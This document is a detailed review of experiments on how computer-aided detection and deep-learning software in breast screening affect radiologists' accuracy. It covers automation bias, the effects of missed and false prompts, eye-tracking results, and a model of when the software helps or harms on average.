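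For each class, the reader's miss rate is the rate she would have if the software marked every cancer, plus the software's miss rate multiplied by t(x), the difference a software miss makes to her own miss rate. A low t(x) does not prove that the software is harmless. Readers who distrusted it completely and ignored the prompts would have a t(x) of 0, but the marks could still distract them and make them miss more cancers than they would without the software.

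### Which software misses matter most

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented figures that they consider realistic in size. The last two rows follow from the ones above them.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software's miss rate | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader's miss rate when the software marks the cancer | 0.14 | 0.40 |
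| Reader's miss rate when the software misses it | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Index t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader's overall miss rate | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The reader misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial but only 18.9% in routine screening. Her skill and the software are the same in both settings, and the whole difference comes from the smaller share of difficult cancers in routine screening.

Suppose the developers can cut the software's miss rate to a tenth of its current value, but for only one class of cancer. Improving it on easy cancers lowers the reader's miss rate in the field from 0.189 to 0.187. Improving it on difficult cancers lowers the rate to 0.171, even though these are only a tenth of all cancers.

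Per 1,000 cancers, the improvement on easy cases eliminates about 57 software misses, but the reader recalls only two more women. The reader would have found most of those cancers anyway, and the prompt makes little difference to the rest. The improvement on difficult cases eliminates about 37 software misses, and the reader recalls 18 more women. The version improved on easy cases would score higher in a test of the software alone, with a sensitivity of 95% compared with 93% for the other, but readers using it miss more cancers.

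This is the reasoning behind the suggestion to tune software towards the cancers that people tend to miss. Average figures cannot reveal such an opportunity. In this example, the software's average miss rate in the field is 0.104 and the average index t(x) is 0.086. Combining only these averages gives a prediction that the reader misses 17.5% of cancers. The true figure is 18.9%, because the software fails most often on the cancers where its failure matters most. The difference comes from a second covariance, between the software's miss rate and t(x), which here accounts for more of the reader's misses than the product of the two averages does.

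The example leaves out the false prompts that an improvement can add. Developers can often make software miss fewer cancers by letting it place more false prompts, but too many make the software useless. If software got better at detecting difficult cancers but placed many more prompts, the reader might also do worse on easy ones.

### The floor, and readers who adapt

Some of the reader's misses would remain even if the software marked every cancer. In the invented example, perfect software would lower her miss rate in the field from 18.9% to 16.6%. The remaining misses are cancers that she fails to recall although the software has marked them. Only a change in how she responds can reduce them, for instance through training that helps her recognise a correct prompt among the false ones.

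For any one class of cancer, the model is a straight line on a graph with the software's miss rate on the horizontal axis and the reader's on the vertical axis. The line starts at the floor and rises with a slope of t(x). Improving the software moves the result left along this line only if the reader keeps responding to the software's successes and failures in the same way. If she begins to rely on it more, the line itself changes.

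A very small change in the reader's behaviour can cancel a gain. In the example, the improvement on easy cancers disappears if her miss rate on those marked correctly rises from 14% to about 14.3%. She might not notice becoming that much less attentive, and a trial would need a great many cancers to detect the change.

Strigini and colleagues expect such adaptation to be weak when the software changes only a little, because readers rarely see it miss a cancer. At the rate in the example, a British reader who sees about 45 cancers a year would see the software miss four or five of them, and might not learn of every miss. She would hardly notice if the number halved. Readers see false prompts far more often. Early CAD produced about two marks per case, so a reader would soon notice if a new version produced half as many, and might start to take each one more seriously.

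It is unclear whether longer experience raises or lowers the index. Taylor and colleagues suggest that readers might make better use of prompts after working with them for longer. Alberdi and colleagues are less optimistic in their handbook chapter. Readers learn from experience that the software can fail but is usually right, so they may come to treat an image without prompts as normal. They are also most likely to notice a software miss when they can easily see the cancer themselves, which is when they least need help. What they learn about the software's weaknesses may therefore not cover the cancers for which a missing prompt is most dangerous.

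### Influence or mixed difficulty

Shared difficulty can produce a large gap between the reader's two miss rates even if she ignores the software's prompts. If a class contains both easier and harder cancers, the ones the software misses will mostly be the harder ones, and the reader will miss more of those too. A large gap is therefore not enough to show that she follows the software.

The figures for the 44 readers, who worked without prompts, show how large this effect can be. Suppose, as before, that the reader's misses are independent of the software's within the easy class and within the difficult class. When all 60 cancers are pooled, the reader misses 45% of those the software missed and 16% of those it marked. The index is then 0.29, although its true value within each class is 0.

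Dividing the cancers into finer classes reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because cases within a class may still differ in difficulty. Having readers assess the same cases with and without the software's output separates the two explanations, because any gap that exists when the output is hidden must come from the cases.

The British trial did this, and Alberdi and colleagues give the miss rates for both conditions:

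| | Prompts hidden | Prompts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's miss rate when the software marked the cancer | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Reader's miss rate when the software missed it | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 43.1 | 47.0 |

More than nine-tenths of the gap was present before readers saw any prompts. It widened by about four points once they saw them, because they missed slightly fewer of the marked cancers and slightly more of the others. Either shift alone could be due to chance, but comparing each reader's paired decisions on the same cancers suggests that the prompts had some effect.

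The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for better software. If the whole gap of 47 points were due to influence, software that marked every cancer, including the quarter now left unmarked, would cut the reader's miss rate from 24% to 12%. If only the extra four points were due to influence, the same software would lower her miss rate by about one point. The actual reduction could be larger than one point, because a correct prompt might help more with hard cancers than with the mostly easy ones that the software already marks.

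Even a paired comparison gives an average, in which help on some cancers can offset harm on others. Routine screening usually provides no such pairs, because a reader who always has the prompts does not also assess the same mammogram without them. Programmes could ask readers to record an opinion before the prompts appear, but expecting the prompts may change how they read.

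## Reader experiments with early prompting software

Taylor and colleagues ran the British trial behind the probability model to find out whether prompts make screening readers more accurate, and whether a radiographer with the software could replace a radiologist as the second reader. On average, the prompts made almost no difference. Later analyses of the same data, and a follow-up experiment with cancers that the software had mostly missed, suggest that this average combines small gains on some cancers with losses on others. The size of the losses is much less certain.

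### A trial with no average effect

Fifty readers from five English centres took part: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. Each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without. At least a week separated the two readings of a set, and the order was random for each reader. For each case, the reader could recall the woman, pass her as normal, or ask for a discussion while leaning towards recall or normal.

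Readers recalled 75.8% of the cancers with prompts and 75.3% without them. They wrongly recalled 18.2% of the normal cases with prompts and 18.3% without. Radiographers did about as well as radiologists in both conditions, so the software did not help the less qualified readers more than the others.

Taylor and colleagues then tried a set of 120 cases chosen to favour the software. It included 44 cancers that film readers had previously missed, with preference given to those that the software marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, with a confidence interval for the difference from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4. Specificity rose from 86% to 87%, and chance could explain either rise. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the software placed too many false prompts and missed too many subtle cancers, and that prompts cannot help a reader decide what a feature is.

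To check whether readers had ignored the prompts, Alberdi and colleagues looked at cases on which the same reader had decided differently in the two readings.

| | Better with prompts | Worse with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers the software missed | 73 | 89 |
| Normal cases without any prompt | 103 | 42 |
| Normal cases with prompts | 443 | 495 |

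Readers changed their decision in 422 (14%) of 2,988 pairs of readings of a cancer, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by only 18. Many of these changes may be unrelated to the software, because experts often judge the same film differently when they see it again. Nobody in the trial read the films twice under the same conditions, so the number of unrelated changes is unknown.

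The direction of the changes is more informative. Readers mostly improved on cancers that the software marked and mostly got worse on cancers that it missed. In a test that treats each cancer as one observation, such a contrast would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, given that the software missed only 15 of the cancers.

The clearest effect was on normal cases without prompts, where false recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. Treating an image without prompts as normal helped these healthy women, but it could also lead readers not to recall a woman whose cancer the software had not marked.

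### Twenty cancers that the software missed

The trial contained too few unmarked cancers to measure that harm. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases from the collection that the manufacturer used to train its algorithm. Of the 30 cancers in the set, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong places and left 9 unmarked. Each of the trial's own 60-case sets contained about five cancers that the software had missed. The researchers otherwise kept the new set as similar to the trial's sets as they could, so that readers would treat it as a continuation of the trial.

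Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set once, with prompts. At this stage the researchers only wanted to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the software has missed, and had planned no comparison group. But the readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial, and the weakest reader recalled 27%. Of the nine cancers the software had not marked, only one was recalled by a majority of readers, and seven were each passed as normal by at least 18 of the 20.

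Either the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same films without prompts. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers. Six of the most senior among them then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and rated how hard it was to detect. From their ratings, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, four unmarked and two wrongly marked. The last two rows of the table leave out these six.

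| Cancers | Number | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 9 |
| Wrongly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% | 13 |
| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% | 25 |
| Wrongly marked, visible | 9 | 55% | 67% | 12 |
| Unmarked, visible | 5 | 33% | 54% | 21 |

The readers without prompts did better in every row, including the first, where the software had made no mistake. The nine-point gap there could be due to chance, or these readers could have been more willing to recall in general. They also recalled more of the normal cases, 14% compared with 10%. If nine points of the gap in every row come from a general difference between the groups, the missing prompts account for the remaining 4 points on wrongly marked cancers and 16 on unmarked ones. Without the invisible cancers, the remainders are 3 and 12.

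Subtracting nine points everywhere is a crude correction, because a reader who becomes more willing to recall will recall few more of the cancers that nearly everyone already recalls, but more of those that readers disagree about. Comparing odds allows for this. The odds of recalling a correctly marked cancer were 2.1 times as high without prompts as with them. If the same factor applied to the unmarked cancers, readers without prompts would have recalled 36% of them. They recalled 46%, which leaves a difference of 10 points to attribute to the missing prompts. For the five visible unmarked cancers, the expected figure is 51% and the observed figure 54%, a difference of only 3 points. For wrongly marked cancers, no difference remains, whether or not the invisible ones are included.

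The two groups clearly differed, but missing prompts could account for anywhere from a few points of the difference to well over ten, depending on the correction. The estimate for visible unmarked cancers is also based on only five cancers.

Leaving out the six cancers may itself distort the result. The published percentages imply that readers recalled these six women in nearly half of the readings without prompts and in fewer than a fifth of those with prompts. Readers recalled healthy women much less often. They may have recalled the six women because of something other than the cancer, since most of the six women's films were of dense breasts and of poor technical quality. But if some of the cancers did leave visible signs on the films, the exclusion removes cases on which the prompts made a large difference.

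### Objections to the comparison

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the results of the first. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. This imbalance probably did not produce the result, because radiologists had done no worse than the others in the trial, and here the group with more radiologists recalled fewer cancers.

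Half of the cases were cancers, compared with about 1% in screening, and readers may behave differently when cancer is common. Alberdi and colleagues reply that both groups read the same set, so the high share of cancers can hardly explain why one group did worse. This is a fair argument that a difference exists, but it does not help to predict how large the effect would be in a screening programme, and the researchers advise caution about that.

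A more serious limitation is that the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers how much worse the software would perform on this set, because a warning would have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. In the trial, the readers had learned that the software marked about three-quarters of the cancers, but on this set it marked only a third. One in three images without prompts contained a cancer, compared with between one in twelve and one in four in the trial's sets.

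Some readers did not notice the change. Ten of the 20 completed a questionnaire afterwards. Eight of these thought that the new set contained no more cancers than the earlier ones, and eight found it at least as easy to read. Four believed that the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five considered its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Ten replies are weak evidence about readers in general, but they show that an experienced reader can read 60 cases with 20 software misses without realising that anything is wrong.

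The experiment is therefore best seen as a test of what happens when software performs far worse than its users have come to expect. It probably overstates the harm from software that is working as usual, but it may give a fair estimate of the harm from a fault or an unsuitable threshold that users haven't been told about.

### Why a missing prompt can lead to a missed cancer

Alberdi and colleagues propose two mechanisms by which readers could miss a cancer that the software fails to mark. A reader who sees no prompts may search the image less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or she may notice something ambiguous, see that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless.

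The second mechanism, reduced search, fits what some readers said while thinking aloud over their cases. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues call it plausible but say they found no evidence of it in either the trial or the follow-up. A later study by Trafton Drew's team supports it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*, readers in that study spent less time searching outside the marked areas.

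A third possibility is that readers who work with prompts need stronger suspicion to recall a woman whose mammogram has no prompt. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, suggest that readers might do this because prompts lead to extra recalls and a screening programme can handle only a limited number. A higher threshold would lower recalls of every kind, which is roughly what happened in the follow-up experiment. Readers with prompts recalled fewer cancers in all three categories and fewer normal cases, whether these were prompted (8% compared with 13%) or not (6% compared with 12%). But a group of readers who were simply more reluctant to recall women would have produced the same pattern.

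These mechanisms call for different remedies. Requiring readers to record their opinions before seeing the prompts keeps them from quietly dropping a finding because the software did not mark it, but it does not keep them from using a higher threshold. Recording opinions first also takes time, and time pressure is another reason for an incomplete search.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the common use of "complacency" for such errors. They argue that calling them that means blaming the reader, and that several of the mechanisms behind the errors do not require her to trust the software. A reader who has to explain away one false prompt after another may have less attention left for the rest of the image. If a correct prompt appears in a cluster of obviously false ones, she may dismiss it along with them.

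Relying on a missing prompt can also be rational, because women whose images have no prompts are less likely to have cancer. In the screening sample that Gilbert and colleagues studied, about one woman in 120 had a cancer that the original readers had found. Among women whose images had no prompts, the figure was at most about one in 700.

Readers most need help with doubtful features, but a missing prompt is much less informative for these because the software tends to miss the cancers that readers find hard. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers can ignore missing prompts entirely, and suggest giving readers a rule of thumb for how much weight to put on them.

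### Which readers gain and which lose

Povyakalo and colleagues went back to the original trial to see whether the effect of prompts depends on the reader and on the cancer. A cancer's difficulty was again the share of readers who missed it without prompts, which was 0 for 18 of the 60 cancers. They measured a reader's skill, also without prompts, as follows:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

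A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

The team then fitted two regression models, one to the readings with prompts and one to those without. Each model estimated the probability that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates was the apparent effect of the prompts for that combination of reader and cancer. A map of these differences showed a region of gains and a region of losses. The team divided the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5 to check this pattern against the raw data.

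With prompts, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra recalls in nearly 2,000 decisions. The 6 most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer recalls in 90 decisions.

It makes some sense that missing prompts would harm the best readers most. As Alberdi and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter, weaker readers rarely recognise a difficult cancer anyway, so a missing prompt can hardly make them do worse. They cite a similar result for spelling and grammar checkers, where unflagged errors harmed the work of skilled writers more than that of less skilled ones.

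The loss of 14.5 points is nevertheless uncertain. It is based on only six readers and 15 cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the gains and losses lay. The confidence intervals do not account for that choice, so they make the result look more certain than it is. When Taylor and colleagues analysed the same trial, they found no evidence that prompts affect able and less able readers differently.

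The six may also have been selected partly by luck. Some readers will have scored well without prompts partly because they had a good day, and such readers tend to do worse the next time, whatever the conditions. Without prompts, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers 29%. A fall of 14.5 points takes the six to about 26%, close to the other readers and roughly where they would end up if much of their lead had been luck. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely because the readers' skill scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. But the relation narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.08), so this is weak evidence against luck.

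### What readers marked on the images

A recall counts as correct in these analyses if the woman has cancer, even if the reader was worried about a harmless spot elsewhere. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined how often this happened. Readers in the trial had drawn every suspicious area on a paper form and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers traced these marks, the software's prompts and the true position of each cancer onto transparencies to tell which marks referred to the same spot. They had records for 59 of the 60 cancers and concentrated on the 45 that at least one reader had failed to recall.

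In about 13.5% of the recalls of these women, the reader had not marked the cancer as suspicious. This happened 196 times with prompts and 196 times without, so prompts did not make it more common. Only 78 combinations of reader and cancer appear in both counts, which suggests that these recalls were largely haphazard. The exact share depends on what counts as marking the cancer, but experiments that record only whether a woman was recalled credit readers with some cancers they did not identify.

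The 45 cancers showed 82 separate features, such as a mass or a cluster of calcifications. The software had correctly prompted 48 of them. Readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a correctly prompted feature as suspicious than when they read the same image without prompts. For the other 34 features, they were 3.7 points less likely to do so. These gains and losses almost cancel, which explains how readers could respond to prompts without any change in their average sensitivity.

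This comparison avoids the main weakness of the follow-up experiment because the same readers saw the same images with and without prompts, in random order. The loss on features without a correct prompt was about four points, much smaller than the 25-point gap between the two separate groups in the follow-up experiment. The smaller figure is a more credible estimate for software that performs as readers expect. However, few of the software's misses in the trial were entirely unmarked, and the loss on those could be larger.

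The forms also allow a partial test of the two mechanisms. Readers became 4.7 points less likely to mark the unprompted features at all, which fits a less thorough search. If they had noticed these features and only judged them less serious, they might still have marked them with a low rating. The drop does not prove that they searched less thoroughly, however, because the instructions asked them to mark only features that suggested cancer or needed further investigation, so they could have noticed a feature, dismissed it and left it off the form.

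False prompts had a stronger effect on what readers marked than correct ones. In the women with cancer, a false prompt made a reader 12 points more likely to mark the harmless area and 5 points more likely to rate it as suspicious, while a correct prompt added only two or three points. Some of this is unavoidable, since a prompt that makes readers examine more features gives them more chances to misjudge one. Readers had also noticed most of the cancers without help, so correct prompts had fewer chances to help.

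The researchers repeated the analysis by skill and difficulty on these features, measuring both across all readings, prompted and unprompted. This avoids most of the bias from readers who happened to do well in one condition. They again found gains for the less skilled majority and an apparent loss for the best 10% to 20% of readers, on features of medium difficulty. The data come from the same trial, so this is not independent confirmation.

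These estimates cover only features that the software prompted correctly, so missing prompts cannot have caused the loss. The prompts may have distracted the best readers. Or those readers, after seeing so many false prompts, may have taken a prompt on a marginal feature as a sign that it was harmless.

### Experiments that changed the prompts

In all of these British studies, the software determined which cancers had a prompt, so the unmarked ones tended to be harder to detect. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) describes an experiment that varied the prompts on the same images. Seven radiologists read 120 on-screen cases, 85 of which contained a mass or a cluster of calcifications. They read the cases once without prompts and in four prompted versions, which marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and had an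 average of either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

The most accurate prompts improved the radiologists' performance compared with no prompts. As the prompts became less accurate, performance declined, and the radiologists missed more abnormalities in unprompted areas. All seven radiologists showed the same trend. The images did not change, so the overall decline must come from the prompts. The increase in misses in unprompted areas is harder to interpret, because the less sensitive setting left more abnormalities, and different ones, without a prompt.

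False prompts mattered more for detecting masses, and missing prompts mattered more for detecting calcifications. At the lower setting, a normal four-image examination would have about two false prompts, close to the number that the software in the British trial produced. At the higher setting it would have eight, more than readers would be likely to see in practice. As in the British experiments, abnormal cases were far more common than in screening.

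An American experiment came closer to the British design. Patient Care Online reports that Taplin and colleagues selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening examinations and had 19 radiologists read them with and without software. Overall sensitivity barely changed. But when the software did not mark a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read the same mammogram without it. According to the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, sensitivity rose for visible cancers that the software marked and fell for those it did not. The British trial found the same pattern with a different team, readers and films, and this agreement is the best reason to believe that the effect is real.

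Gilbert and colleagues reached a different conclusion using about 10,000 examinations, in which cancers were nearly as rare as in ordinary screening. Readers recalled 97 of the 119 correctly prompted cancers (82%) and 29 of the 193 cancers without a correct prompt (15%). Gilbert and colleagues argue that the 29 recalls show that missing prompts did not mislead readers. *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, an earlier conference abstract by Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), makes the same claim.

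The 29 recalls show that readers sometimes trusted their own judgement when the software had marked nothing or the wrong place. It is unknown how many of the other 164 cancers the same readers would have recalled without the software, because nobody read the films without it. The result is therefore compatible both with no harm and with a loss of the size found in the British trial.

Long training and the need to record a first opinion may also have protected Gilbert's readers better than Taylor's. The abstract suggests that a second look at a mammogram may alone improve a reader's performance. Neither team had a group of readers who looked twice without software, which would be needed to separate that benefit from the effect of the prompts.

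## Reader experiments with deep-learning software

Early CAD marked places on the image and left the reader to judge them. Deep-learning software adds a score, and in some experiments it also suggests a category for the whole breast. A reader can therefore accept a wrong score or category, as well as overlook a cancer that the software did not mark. In two of the main experiments, readers did far worse on cases where the software was wrong. In a third, radiologists became more accurate overall. The same software could produce all three results, because its average effect depends on how often it is wrong.

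### Wrong suggestions from a simulated system

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

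The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding that needs an early follow-up, 4 a suspicious finding that calls for a biopsy, and 5 a finding that is very likely to be cancer. Category 0 is for incomplete examinations, and 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

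| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists typically rated two or three correctly, and very experienced ones five or six. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the "moderately experienced" group had read mammograms for only 13 months on average, and the "very experienced" group for almost 11 years. Inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two.

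These falls do not mean that radiologists missed that many more cancers, because some errors, such as rating a breast 2 instead of 1, change nothing for the woman. Rating it 2 instead of 4, however, could delay her diagnosis. A suggested category that is too low corresponds to a miss by the software, and one that is too high to a false prompt. The inexperienced group was more easily drawn towards categories that were too high, which in screening would mean more needless recalls. Its average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups.

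Real software fails mostly on hard images, but a simulated system lets researchers place errors on easy ones too. However, the radiologists never rated these mammograms without suggestions, so it is unknown how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone. Some of the errors would probably have occurred anyway, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. Difficulty could explain the whole gap of 37 to 60 percentage points only if the 12 mammograms were much harder than the rest.

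The experiment cannot show how often wrong advice would mislead radiologists in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). In it, 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, again with simulated suggestions. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right and 8 were wrong. Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestions, and did so for 84% of the mammograms. They gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Overall, 64% of their ratings were correct, compared with the 73%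 they would have reached by copying every suggestion.

Half of the wrong suggestions were too low and half too high. Radiologists rated the breast too low in 73% of cases where the suggestion was too low, and too high in 58% of cases where it was too high. Falsely reassuring suggestions were therefore at least as persuasive as false alarms, but there were only four breasts of each kind, so the difference may come from the images. More than half of these radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, whereas a British screening reader with 5,000 examinations a year reads about a hundred a week.

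### Cancers that a commercial system missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten screening specialists from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without software. Six weeks later the specialists read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial software product. A camera tracked their eyes in both rounds. The software displayed a prompt on any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

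The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had marked 26 of the 40 cancers correctly and missed 14, and it gave false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal cases. On the cancers the software missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it, which means the median reader recalled 10 of the 14 when working alone and five or six with the software. On the false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it.

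The study had only ten readers, but their results seem to have been consistent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. The study used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores. With ten pairs, the lowest p-value an exact version of this test can give is 0.002, and it gives that value only if all ten scores change in the same direction. If the pairs were each reader's two scores, every reader recalled fewer of these cancers with the software.

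The selection of the 14 cancers is a bigger limitation. Software can only cause a reader to miss a cancer that she would have recalled without it, and these readers would have recalled most of the 14. In the British trial of early CAD, readers without prompts recalled only 43% of the cancers that the software missed. With prompts they recalled 41%, a relative drop of about one in twenty. In the newer experiment, the drop was nearly one in two. Radiologists may trust modern software more, but the newer set also contained more cancers that were visible to readers but missed by the software.

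Every reader also read the cases without the software first. Remembering the cases probably helped readers in the second round, which would hide some of the harm from the software. But readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women, which would explain both the lower sensitivity on cancers and the higher specificity on normal cases. In that case, they should also have missed more of the 26 cancers that the software had marked, but the abstract gives no figures for these. Having half the readers start with the software would have helped to separate its effect from the effect of reading order.

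Specificity may also have risen because low scores reassured readers. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the software placed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the software. In the study, the case counts as a false alarm because any region that scores 10 or more gets a prompt. However, a reader can reasonably take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign that the area is probably harmless. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false prompts. In cases like this one, readers may instead have followed the software, and been reassured about a healthy woman by a low score just as they were reassured about a woman with cancer by a missing prompt.

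These normal cases were also very unusual. Working alone, the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, whereas English services recall about 4% of everyone they screen. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about false recalls in ordinary screening.

The researchers advise manufacturers to reduce the software's misses without adding prompts, because readers took longer on cases with more prompts. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering the software's detection threshold would reduce misses but add prompts, so meeting both goals requires a better algorithm.

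Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little previous experience with such software. More experience could change the effect in either direction, as with early CAD. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, warns that even experienced radiologists might miss a change in performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases.

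### What eye movements can show

A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second when they worked alone and 0.44 with the software, or about 14 and 13 fixations in a 30-second reading. People normally make several fixations a second, so these figures must include only some of them, perhaps the longer ones or those in certain areas.

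Fixations also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on where this happened. AuntMinnie reported the change for missed cancers. According to the researchers' own abstract, which is more reliable, and Hall's report, it occurred for false alarms. If the abstract is correct, the only evidence of reduced search on missed cancers is the small fall in the rate of fixations.

Taib and colleagues interpret this fall as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. This is plausible, but the measurements support it only weakly. Looking at one fewer spot in 30 seconds would not normally make a reader miss almost half the cancers she could have found, unless the spot she skipped happened to be the cancer. Missing a cancer may also reduce search, since a reader who has noticed nothing suspicious has no reason to look again. Telling failures of search from failures of judgement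 would require knowing how often readers looked at the cancer and still decided against recall.

The eye tracking provides some evidence that the fixed order did not simply make readers hurry through familiar images. If it had, they should have searched less on every case, but their fixations changed only when the software was wrong. The fixed order could still have made readers more reluctant to recall women without changing how they moved their eyes.

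### An experiment in which accuracy improved

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, both with and without decision support. The software was Transpara 2.1.0, according to *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025).

| | Without software | With software |
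|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

The AUC is the probability that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The improvement in AUC was statistically significant, as were the changes in the area covered and the time spent on the lesion. The rise in sensitivity, 50 more recalls in 900 readings of a cancer, could be due to chance (p = 0.06), as could the changes in specificity and reading time. The AUC can improve more clearly than sensitivity because it also reflects changes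 in suspicion too small to change the recall decision.

Radiologists using the software did not look at the lesion any sooner, but they looked at it for a second longer. This suggests that the software helped them more with judging a lesion than with noticing it. Early CAD was not designed to help with judging lesions.

Meanwhile, the area of the breast that the radiologists examined shrank by about a seventh. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, while Taib and colleagues describe a similar narrowing as reduced effort. A narrower search saves time if the software has marked the right place, but is risky if the cancer is somewhere else. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers says low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. She accepts that wrong advice could lead to missed cancers,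 but considers the risk relatively low because the software performs as well as radiologists. Good average performance limits how often the software misses a cancer, but does not make each miss less misleading to the radiologist.

### How gains and losses balance

Suppose that software misses a share m of cancers. It raises a reader's sensitivity by g percentage points on the cancers it marks and lowers it by l points on those it misses. The overall change is:

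change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × g − m × l

For l, take the 32 points that Taib's readers lost. The gain is harder to estimate, so assume for illustration that it is 10 points. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the results would be:

| Share of cancers the software misses | Extra recalls among marked cancers | Recalls lost among missed cancers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 16 | +79 |
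| 10% | 90 | 32 | +58 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | +16 |
| 35% | 65 | 112 | −47 |

If the software misses 10% of cancers, sensitivity rises by 5.8 points, close to the 5.6 that Gommers and colleagues observed. Their result is therefore compatible with a loss as severe as the one in Taib's experiment, provided that the software missed few of the cancers in their set. If the software misses 35%, as it did with the cancers that Taib and colleagues selected, a reader who responds to it in the same way does worse on average.

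The break-even miss rate for the software is g / (g + l), or about 24% with these figures. If the loss is only 2 points, as in the British trial of early CAD, the software could miss up to 83% of cancers before it did harm on average. An experiment that reports only average accuracy cannot show which situation applies.

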